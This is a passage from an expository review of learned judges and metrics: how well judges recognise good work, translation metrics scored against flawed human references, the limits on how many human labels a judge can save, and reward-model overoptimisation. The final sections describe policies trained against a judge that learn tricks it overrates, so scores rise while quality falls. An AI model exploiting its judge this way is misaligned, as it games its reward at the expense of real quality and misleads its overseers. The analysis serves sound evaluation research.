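average quality of the output it chooses from N − average quality of a single output.

If we draw 100 human answers in the three-answer example, there is a 63% chance that at least one is the rare answer. A perfect judge that always chose the best of the 100 would get an average quality of 7.54, for a gap of 3.28. A good judge can therefore do much better than the vote, which stops at 5.

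The flawed reward model described earlier, which ranks the rare answer last, would almost always choose the common answer, yet its gap would still be positive, at 0.74. A positive gap therefore shows that a judge is useful on ordinary outputs, but not that it can recognise exceptional ones.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for nearly the opposite quantity. It defines the gap as the share of questions with at least one correct output, minus the share for which the judge picks a correct output. If only the rare answer counts as correct, this gap is 63 percentage points for the flawed reward model and zero for the perfect judge.

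#### Evidence that judges can exceed their own work

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human summaries and on people's verdicts about whether summaries had flaws (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). When a model wrote two summaries and chose the one it rated less likely to be flawed, the result was better, on average, than if the model had written only one. The researchers found the same for tasks such as addition and logic puzzles, except when a model couldn't do the task at all.

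Saunders and colleagues also had the models write criticisms, checked whether the criticisms were valid, and then used them to choose between outputs. For summaries and logic puzzles, this worked less well than the models' yes-or-no verdicts, which suggests that the models could detect some flaws they didn't explain. For addition and a reading test, the written criticisms worked better. Saunders and colleagues note that a model judging summaries might also recognise a careless writer's style without noticing any particular flaw.

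In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in fiction. Two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to those written in a single attempt. This preference was stronger when the models had more stories to choose from, and the gap was larger for the larger model. But GPT-5.2 is also a language model, so some of this agreement may reflect preferences that the models share.

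In the same study, the researchers trained the smaller model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The copy compared stories on one criterion at first, and the researchers added more as training went on. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Because the judge was a copy of the original model, this is good evidence that a judge can reward work better than it could produce itself. It doesn't show that the judge can recognise work above the human level, because the readers didn't compare the stories with any by human authors.

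*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports similar results in mathematics. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours checking individual steps in AI solutions to difficult problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the steps of their own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem. This comparison favors judging, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, while a guess at the next step of a proof is almost never right. A fairer measure averages a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones, so that guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% on this measure across all the solutions.

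Davidson and colleagues tracked the gap during training, using invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. All eight of their models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and recognition survived later training on other facts better than recall did. However, when the researchers trained the models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A judge could similarly continue to approve work that meets an outdated standard.

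#### Evidence that judges need the skill they judge

Other measurements show that how well a model judges an answer depends heavily on how well it can solve the problem itself. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, better solvers had little advantage as judges, and on hard ones the advantage appeared only above a certain level of ability.

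The judges were also less likely to accept a correct answer when the problem was hard. Zhou and colleagues relate this to mistakes the judges made while working through the problem themselves. A judge that gets the problem wrong has a reason to reject the right answer, as the argument for a ceiling on recognition predicts.

Wrong answers by strong models were harder to detect than wrong answers by weak ones. *Hard2Verify* reports the same pattern. Judges most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. Weak judges called almost every step correct, including the wrong ones. Models that were better at solving very difficult problems tended to be better judges. GPT-4.1 scored 56%, barely better than guessing.

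*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that, on two common benchmarks, judging an answer without a reference solution was almost as hard as answering the question. In such cases, the difference in difficulty may be too small to help a judge much.

Even a small error rate matters when good work is rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs for two problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, although all 48 had serious errors and were written by a much weaker model. If one proof in 100 were correct and the judge accepted it, the same error rate would lead it to accept about 14 of the 99 wrong proofs as well, so only about one in 15 accepted proofs would be correct. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer judges may make fewer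 such errors, but developers will also use them on harder problems and stronger systems.

Judging can also involve production. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a standard, which is judgment, from writing one, which requires generating it from scratch. It finds that when language models list the acceptable answers to a question, their errors are mostly omissions. A judge that follows such a list will reject good answers that are missing from it. Saunders and colleagues give another example of evaluation that may be no easier than the original task. To judge a plan for solving climate change, we may need to answer complex economic questions, which may depend on predicting the effects of climate change.

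#### How high the ceiling is

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a judge can recognise better work than it produces and still become less reliable as the work gets harder. This suggests that a judge's ability to recognise good work has a limit, which is above the level of work it can produce and rises as the judge becomes more capable. The gap between the two depends on how hard the work is to check.

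None of these experiments shows where that limit lies for a judge trained only on human work. Developers trained many of the newer models partly with verifiers, so some of their judging ability may not come from imitation. Saunders and colleagues' models are a cleaner test because they learned only to predict existing text and labels. But the summaries they judged were easy enough for people to evaluate in about ten minutes, so the study provides little evidence about work beyond human level.

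The choice of labels may matter more than whether a judge imitates humans. If a judge is trained on reviewers' first impressions, its labels contain any mistake that all the reviewers share. Scientific Judge learned from citations, which can correct such a mistake once other researchers have tried the idea.

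## When the evaluated system is better than its reference

The limits of a learned judge do little harm while the systems it evaluates are clearly worse than people. Translation systems are no longer always clearly worse. This change is unusually well documented because experts have marked human and machine translations by the same rules.

### How a human translation becomes the standard

Most automatic metrics for translation compare a machine's version of a text with a person's version, the human reference. The simplest ones measure overlap. For example, chrF counts the short sequences of characters that the two versions share. A learned metric is a language model that scores the machine's version using the human reference and usually the source text. It is trained on experts' ratings of earlier translations until its scores come close to theirs.

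Many of these ratings come from WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. In the MQM rating method, experts mark every error in a segment, usually a sentence or a short passage. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, so lower scores are better. For example, a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7.

An overlap metric penalises any improvement on the reference. Suppose the source text gives the day of a meeting as Thursday, but the human translator wrote "The meeting is on Tuesday". A machine translation with the correct day matches four of the reference's five words, while one with the same mistake matches all five and scores higher.

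A learned metric can avoid this error by checking the day against the source. But for years the reference was usually the better translation, so differences between the two were usually machine errors. A metric trained on such data can learn to treat differences as errors. It will then underrate a system whose differences are improvements, which is another case of distribution shift.

### How often machines beat the reference

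WMT's experts score the human reference as they would a competing system. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected the results for 2022 to 2024 in *REBEAL*. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs where experts scored one. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where it ranked 12th of 16. In 2024, it ranked first in none of the three pairs.

| Language pair, 2024 | Error score, human | Error score, best system | Human rank | Human segments with an error |
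|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, reference A | 2.23 | 1.69 (Dubformer) | 9 of 19 | 47.6% |
| English to German, reference B | 1.96 | 1.69 (Dubformer) | 6 of 19 | 41.9% |
| English to Spanish | 0.55 | 0.12 (GPT-4) | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 1.38 | 1.25 (Claude 3.5) | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

The language pairs changed from year to year, so the totals are not directly comparable. English to German is the only pair in all three years. Its two references ranked first and third in 2022, its single reference ranked first in 2023, and its two references ranked sixth and ninth in 2024. That is a clear decline, although the texts and the experts also changed.

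The results for individual language pairs are less certain. Only one expert marked each segment in 2024, and the best of more than a dozen systems will look good partly by luck. The 0.13-point lead in Japanese to Chinese could easily be chance. But in English to Spanish, seven systems finished ahead of the human translation.

Over the three years, experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human segments, depending on the pair. This range partly reflects how strict the experts were. They also found the most errors in the machine translations for the two pairs with the most flawed references.

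### What metrics do with a wrong reference

Kim and colleagues also tested how metrics respond to errors in the reference. They took 705 English segments with human-corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged the translations in seven ways, such as adding typos, reversing the meaning of a statement, or replacing names with other names of the same kind. Native speakers who compared a sample of the damaged translations with the undamaged versions preferred the undamaged version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

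Each metric then scored the same machine translation twice, once against the original reference and once against the damaged one. It failed if the damaged reference produced the higher score. The two strongest learned metrics, XCOMET and MetricX, failed in 8% and 7% of cases, averaged over the seven kinds of damage.

Swapped names caused most of the failures. To see whether they would change the result of a competition, the researchers ranked nine translation systems with each set of references. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and the last column shows how many of them changed order in each language.

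| Metric | What it compares | Failures on swapped names | Pairs of systems reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Shared characters | 98% | 6 to 8 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word meanings in context | 95% | 5 to 7 |
| UniTE | Learned from ratings | 65% | 4 to 5 |
| XCOMET | Learned from ratings | 27% | 2 to 3 |
| MetricX | Learned from ratings | 23% | 1 to 3 |

The learned metrics did worse when fewer names were wrong. XCOMET failed in 38% of segments at the lowest level of damage and 9% at the highest. MetricX failed in 30% at the lowest level and 12% at the highest. Real errors resemble the lowest level, because 87% of the human segments with a marked name error had exactly one.

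The figures for chrF are hard to believe, though. Its score rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 when the names in the reference were wrong. If a machine translates a name correctly, changing that name in the reference should leave the translation and the reference with fewer characters in common, so the score should fall slightly.

One of the paper's examples suggests an explanation. The original German sentence, about a device that runs for four hours on a full charge, contains no name. The damaged version adds the name Weber and also rewords the rest. If many damaged references were reworded like this, some may have been closer to the machine's wording than the originals were. The failure rates would then partly reflect differences in wording as well as wrong names, and this could affect the learned metrics too.

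The paper's claim that no metric detects a swapped name is also stronger than its data support. XCOMET and MetricX gave lower scores on average when the names were wrong, but they did so too unreliably to decide between two systems of similar quality.

Both learned metrics also changed their scores surprisingly little when the reference was in the wrong language, such as a Chinese sentence in place of a German one. Kim and colleagues count this as a fault, but it is less serious than it sounds, because a correct Chinese translation still contains the information a metric needs to check the German. For the other five kinds of damage, at most two of the 36 system pairs changed order.

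Another test used real translator errors. The 2024 English-to-German data include two human references, A and B. Kim and colleagues selected 288 segments in which B had no marked error and scored B as if it were a machine translation, with A as the reference. A was also error-free in 73 of these segments and flawed in the other 215.

B's average chrF score was 59.9 when A was sound and 52.2 when A was flawed, although the experts had found nothing wrong with B in either group. XCOMET's score also fell, from 0.961 to 0.910, but a related metric that doesn't use the reference fell from 0.963 to 0.895 on the same segments. The segments where A was flawed may have been harder to translate, so XCOMET's fall is not evidence that A's errors lowered its score. Harder segments could also explain some of the fall in chrF.

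### Better references, or none

An obvious remedy is to pay for better human translations. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compares four human Czech translations of the same English news texts. Two came from ordinary translation companies, one from a high-quality company, and the most expensive from translation scholars who aimed for the best translation they could produce. The paper then checks how often metrics using each reference ranked two machine translations in the same order as human raters did.

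Averaged over six metrics, the agreement was 56.5% and 57.1% with the ordinary translations, 57.7% with the high-quality one, and 57.4% with the scholars' version. The paper reports them as correlations. Adding 1 to a correlation and halving the sum gives the percentage, so 0.154 becomes 57.7%.

The best translation was thus not the most useful reference. Zouhar and Bojar explain that the scholars often restructured sentences so they would read naturally in Czech. The translation systems of 2020 followed the English more closely, so their correct translations matched the scholars' version less well. Human translators who improve on the usual wording can produce a worse reference for scoring other translations.

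Correcting existing translations was better value. After professional translators revised the cheapest translation, it was about as useful a reference as the high-quality one. The machine translations also scored lower against revised references. Their average score on BLEU, a metric based on shared words, fell from 37.1 to 31.0 when the researchers used a revised version of the high-quality reference. The revisions may have removed phrases that matched the machine translations, whether or not those phrases were correct.

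Several references are better than one because they cover more of the correct ways to translate a sentence. Averaging a metric's scores over all four translations raised agreement to 58.3%, and the gains continued up to about seven references. But the references still contain only what human translators thought of, so a machine translation that improves on all of them has no reference that matches it.

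Another remedy is to score each translation relative to the quality of its reference. Kim and colleagues describe a method called RESUME, which subtracts a baseline for the reference from the metric's score, so that a translation can score higher than the human one. The baseline requires an independent measure of the reference's quality. If it came from comparing the reference with itself, the reference would get a perfect score and every other translation would still score lower.

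Metrics that use only the source text are unaffected by errors in human references. They still learn from human ratings, but raters can score a machine translation above a human one. In Zouhar and Bojar's data, the source-only version of one learned metric agreed with human raters 58.6% of the time. The version with a reference agreed between 58.6% and 59.3% of the time, depending on which reference translation it used, so the reference added at most 0.7 percentage points.

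Older language models gained more from a reference. In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score translations from WMT's 2022 competition and checked how often its scores ranked pairs of systems correctly. The scores ranked 89.1% of pairs correctly when GPT-3.5 was given only the reference, and 87.6% when it was given only the source or both. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reached 88.7% with the reference and 80.7% with the source.

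These models were poor at comparing texts across languages, and newer ones may be better. The test also came from a year in which the human references for English to German and English to Russian ranked first. A reference better than every system is a helpful guide, but the result doesn't show that a reference would help as much where seven systems rank above it.

Combining the two kinds of score does not fully solve the problem. Kim and colleagues first averaged them, which can't reduce the number of failures because the source-only score is the same with either reference and cancels out of the comparison. Taking the lower of the two scores reduced XCOMET's failures on lightly swapped names from 38% to 21%. But it did so mostly by ignoring the reference, since it used the source-only score in 55 to 80% of segments.

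The researchers also tried to use a large gap between the two scores as a warning that the reference was wrong. For XCOMET and swapped names, this worked no better than chance. They recommend reporting both scores anyway, since this takes no extra effort and a disagreement can reveal other kinds of error. A source-only metric is also unsafe as a training target, since developers can tune a system to its errors.

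### A human driver as the level to beat

A model of human driving can set a level to beat without defining what counts as good driving, because a collision is a physical outcome that an evaluator can recognise without knowing what a person would have done.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, built such a model and named it NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, by Engström and colleagues at Waymo, describes how it predicts reaction times. The model's driver expects other road users to behave in a certain way and reacts when the evidence against that expectation has built up. This takes longer if a car ahead gradually drifts out of its lane than if it swerves.

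The researchers fitted the model to the reactions of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes recorded by SHRP 2, a large American study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. The modeled driver therefore has human reaction times, but it is better than most humans because it is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, first with NIEON and then with Waymo's automated driver.

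| Driver in the simulation | Collisions avoided | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's automated driver | 75% | 93% |

The automated driver could score higher than NIEON, the human model, because the simulation determined whether the cars collided. If the automated driver avoided a crash by braking half a second before any person would have, it got full credit. A judge that scored resemblance to NIEON would have counted the early braking as an error, just as a likelihood score penalizes move 37.

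Waymo's researchers built the human model and compared it with their own company's automated driver, so independent replication would make the result more convincing. The difference between the two drivers is also only one crash in eight, from a small set of crashes in one city.

Every crash in the study was a situation that people had failed to handle. An automated driver might also crash in situations that people handle easily, and a collection of human crashes contains few of those. The study therefore supports a claim about responding to other drivers' dangerous moves, but not about driving as a whole.

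### Judges that learned from older models

Most text has no equivalent of a collision, so developers keep using a judge as systems improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges trained on older models' answers could mark newer models' answers.

The researchers divided nine language models into two groups by their accuracy on difficult mathematics problems. The older, weaker models solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42 to 50%. Each model answered every problem 20 times. The researchers then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge could not choose between them by recognising which model wrote each.

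The nine judges came from three language models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, each trained in three ways on pairs of answers from the weaker models. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders. The test pairs from the two groups covered the same problems, so problem difficulty could not explain a difference in results.

All nine judges did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models' answers. This may be because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, or because the judges learned clues that only work on the weaker models' answers.

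Retraining helps to separate the two. When the researchers trained new judges on answers by the stronger models, all nine scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers than the old judges had. For example, one Llama judge lost 5.5 points on the stronger models' answers, and its retrained version scored 7.0 points higher than the original on the same test. Most of its loss therefore came from training on the wrong kind of answer.

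Another judge, built on the same Llama model but trained differently, lost 4.1 points and regained only 0.3 after retraining on the stronger models' answers. It still did better on the weaker models' answers, so the stronger models' mistakes seem to have been harder for it to spot.

The retrained judges remained usable on older, weaker models' answers, where they did between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the judges they replaced. Developers can also update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch. When the researchers gave three of the old judges more training on the stronger models' answers, two came within a point of the judges trained on those answers from the start, and the third remained 3.3 points behind.

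Judges' performance fell more on new problems than on answers from new models. They did up to 10.2 points worse on problems they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar problems. The two changes often come together, because developers write harder problems when systems improve.

Outside mathematics, the effect of newer models was smaller. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and history, the loss was between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points.

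The labels in this study came from answer keys, so the newer models' answers could be marked correct or incorrect no matter how much better than the judge those models were. Stories and research ideas have no answer key. Retraining a judge for them would require new human judgments of the newer systems' work, and a judge is supposed to save the expense of collecting those.

The study is also a weak test of what happens when systems improve. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers dropped any problem that a model always solved or never solved, because such problems gave no pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. This removed many of the hardest problems, where a judge would probably do worst.

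### How many human labels a judge can save

If a judge becomes less reliable on newer systems, developers can have people check some of its verdicts and use those checks to correct for the error. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved how much work this can save.

They first show how badly an uncorrected judge can fail. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers as the key to mark two better models. Both models get the same 80 right, but Model A gets 5 more right and Model B gets 15 more.

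Model A agrees with the judge on the 80 questions that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B agrees with the judge on 80 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it scores 85. Model B is the better model, but it scores ten points lower because it repeats fewer of the judge's mistakes. When a judge scores yes-or-no questions by agreement with its own answers, and the models it scores are right everywhere that it is right, their ranking is exactly reversed.

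Real models fit this pattern less neatly, but the problem occurs with them too. When the researchers used a Llama 3 model's answers to mark ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the ranking changed considerably, even though the Llama model was 79% accurate.

#### Correcting the judge

The correction works as follows. The judge marks a very large number of outputs, and people mark a small random sample of them. The estimate of the system's true score is then

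judge's average on all outputs + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample.

Suppose a system gives a good answer 80% of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 640 of the 800 good ones and 40 of the 200 bad ones, for an acceptance rate of 68%. On the sample that humans also mark, their acceptance rate will be about 12 points higher than the judge's. Adding that difference to the judge's 68% gives an estimate of about 80%.

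This estimate is right on average, but the 12 points come from a small sample and so vary by chance. How much they vary depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that, even with unlimited marks from the judge and the best possible weighting, the share of human labels still needed is at least

1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. Its square is

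ρ² = b / (1 − b) × (p − a)² / (a × (1 − a)).

Here b is the system's true score, p is the share of good answers the judge accepts, and a is the share of all answers it accepts. In the example, ρ² = 4 × 0.12² / (0.68 × 0.32) = 0.26. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge therefore needs at least 735 with it.

The table repeats the calculation for other systems, keeping the judge's accuracy at 80% on good answers and 80% on bad ones.

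| System's true score | Judge's average | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 649 |
| 80% | 68% | 735 |
| 95% | 77% | 903 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but it saves less work as the system improves. When the system is right 95% of the time, most of the judge's rejections are false alarms. Of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 190 good ones and 40 bad ones.

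#### The limit and its conditions

The theorem applies when a judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives a good answer. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

This limit applies even when the judge makes only the ideal kind of error. If a system is right 90% of the time, and a judge agrees with people 90% of the time and never misses a bad answer, then out of 1,000 answers the judge correctly rejects the 100 bad ones and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Half of its rejections are therefore wrong, and the evaluation still needs 556 human labels instead of 1,000.

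The proof assumes that each output is either good or bad, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate has to be right on average for every system. It also treats the judge as a black box, using no information about which questions it tends to get wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no, but only for the correction method described above.

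In the experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, judges that gave a yes or no saved less than half of the labels, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, GPT-4 came close to saving half for some systems but never reached it. All these models are old now, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated system, not on how capable either one is.

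A judge can save many more labels if judging is easier than producing the answer. According to a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 20. If the system is right 80% of the time and the judge correctly classifies 98% of both good and bad answers, the formula gives 117 labels instead of 1,000, a factor of 8.5. Dorner and colleagues add that a specialised judge with plenty of training data could also exceed the limit of one half, and that better sampling might help somewhat.

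The same reasoning applies to comparisons between stories. Raychev and colleagues' judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. Suppose it agreed with readers just as often about machine-written stories, and a new system beat human writers in 85% of comparisons. Using the judge could then reduce the number of readers needed to measure that 85% by at most half. If it agreed with readers less often about machine-written stories, as other judges have, the reduction would probably be smaller.

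The theorem is only about the effort needed to measure a system's average score. A judge could still be useful for choosing the best of several outputs, where an occasional mistake may not matter. The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct, which would have been a poor assumption for the 2024 English-to-Spanish references.

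## When a system is trained against its judge

When a judge only evaluates a finished system, its mistakes appear at their ordinary rate. Training the system against the judge raises that rate, because it makes the outputs the judge scores highest more common, including some that the judge overrates.

### Why selection finds the judge's errors

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of a policy's stories follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. If a story is picked at random, its score is as likely to be too low as too high.

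If the policy writes 100 stories and we keep the top scorer, the winner's score averages 8.55 but its quality averages only 6.77. The judge will have overrated it about 99% of the time. A story gets a very high score by being good, by benefiting from a generous error, or both. Quality and error vary equally here, so each contributes half of the winner's lead. In general,

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

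Selection still helps, because 6.77 is better than 5. With errors of this kind, quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but by less than the scores do. Quality falls only if the judge makes much larger errors on some unusual outputs. Suppose one story in 1,000 uses a trick to fool the judge and scores 12 when its quality is 2.

| Stories to choose from | Quality of the winner without the trick | Chance that a trick story wins | Winner's score with the trick | Winner's quality with the trick |
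|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.1% | 5.01 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 6.09 | 1.0% | 7.22 | 6.05 |
| 100 | 6.77 | 9.5% | 8.88 | 6.32 |
| 1,000 | 7.29 | 63% | 11.11 | 3.95 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the quality rises and then collapses, which is called overoptimisation. If a developer tested the judge on 1,000 random stories, about one would be a trick story, and it would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because once the policy has earned a high reward for a trick story, training makes the trick more common.

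### How quality changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's score from the large one, which they treated as true quality.

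They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised policy to the starting one. The gain in true quality, R, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

R = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to the data. The α term is the part of the gain that grows steadily with distance. It is smaller than the growth in the judge's own score, and Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ordinary random errors, like those in the first part of the example. The β term lowers quality. They attribute most of it to distribution shift, since the further the policy moves, the less its outputs resemble those the judge learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding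 length after extra length stops improving the answers.

For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of candidates:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, with a gain of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This is a KL divergence of 4, or choosing from about 150 candidates. Choosing from about 22,000 would raise d to 3 and reduce the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

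In the reinforcement-learning curve, the harmful term grows with the logarithm of d, so the peak comes at a greater distance. But reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so the later peak doesn't make it safer. When the researchers compared the methods at equal judge scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The formula breaks down very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

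The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a policy directly on pairs of outputs, one marked as better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

All these curves show the gap between one model's scores and another's. Gao's experiment treated the large reward model's scores as true quality, even when they were mistaken, so it couldn't measure how far optimisation moved the policy from what people want.

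### Stories trained against a judge

In their study of fiction, Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter evaluator, trained on Reddit votes on human stories, to relabel about 22,000 pairs of human stories. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its labels. Some judges gave only an answer, A or B, and were trained to copy the evaluator's. Others wrote out their reasoning first and were rewarded when their final answer matched the evaluator's.

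Raychev and colleagues then trained policies against these judges. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO made the preferred story more probable relative to the other. Every ten steps, the policy also wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The training judge and the large evaluator both compared these stories, and the researchers computed one set of Elo ratings from the judge's verdicts and another from the evaluator's. The two sets have separate scales, so only changes within each set are meaningful.

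In one run, both the policy and its reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters. The evaluator's rating of the policy rose to 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 at step 460. Over the same period, the training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. On the Elo scale, these changes mean the training judge would pick the later stories about 72% of the time, while the evaluator would pick the earlier ones about 85% of the time.

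Individual ratings are noisy, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The same policy was rated 577 ten steps before the end. A policy trained with an untrained version of the judge rose from 414 to 542 over those ten steps and finished ahead of it. But a fall of about 300 points is much larger than these swings.

#### More accurate judges, worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator on human stories more often than the judges that answered directly did. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore pick a reasoning judge. But policies trained with the direct judges received higher peak ratings from the evaluator in seven of eight matched comparisons.

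| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Direct judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
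| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, and five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons between stories. Each setting had a single training run, so a repeat could give a different result.

The same reversal appeared between two checkpoints of one reasoning judge. The judge agreed with the evaluator on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy.

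Accuracy on human stories counts every mistake equally, but a mistake affects training only if the policy writes the kind of story that triggers it. A weakness that the policy can exploit for every prompt can ruin the training run. In the best-of-n example, a judge that made slightly larger ordinary errors but didn't overrate stories that used the trick could score lower on a test and still select much better stories.

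Raychev and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge, rewarded only for its final answer, may learn arguments that work on human stories but fail on the policy's stories. They didn't test this. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the study doesn't show that written reasoning was the cause.

#### The evaluator is also a learned reference

Raychev and colleagues stress that their main result depends on the large evaluator, which is itself a learned reference. Nobody checked its preferences on the policies' stories, so the fall from 803 to 501 shows only that two learned judges came to disagree. Human readers might have disliked the later stories too, but the researchers didn't ask any.

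The evaluator also has more in common with the judges that seemed to do better. Like them, it answers directly and was trained by the same method, and it comes from the same Qwen family as every model in the study. The direct judges may have trained better policies partly because their preferences were closer to the evaluator's. The paper suggests that trained judges may revert to the preferences they had before training when they score unfamiliar stories. Comparing the evaluator with its untrained version on early and late stories would help test this.

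A limited check with another judge was inconclusive. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from the two kinds of run and chose those from runs trained with a direct judge in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%).

At the peak of the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a direct judge of the same size, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, which is another reason for caution. Anyone reading the whole set would mind the repetition, though readers comparing only two stories might not.

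### Translations chosen by the metric that grades them

The story study lacked a human check, but translation has one because experts rate the systems at WMT. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same or a related metric both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

In one experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters produced 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English text. A metric scored each candidate against the others, which stood in for a human reference, and the method chose the one that scored best. The table compares this method with ordinary translation, in which the model takes the most probable word at each step. COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics, chrF counts shared characters, and a lower MetricX score is better.

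| How the system chose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable words | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 1.40 |
| Best of 20 by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 1.30 |
| Best of 20 by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 1.29 |

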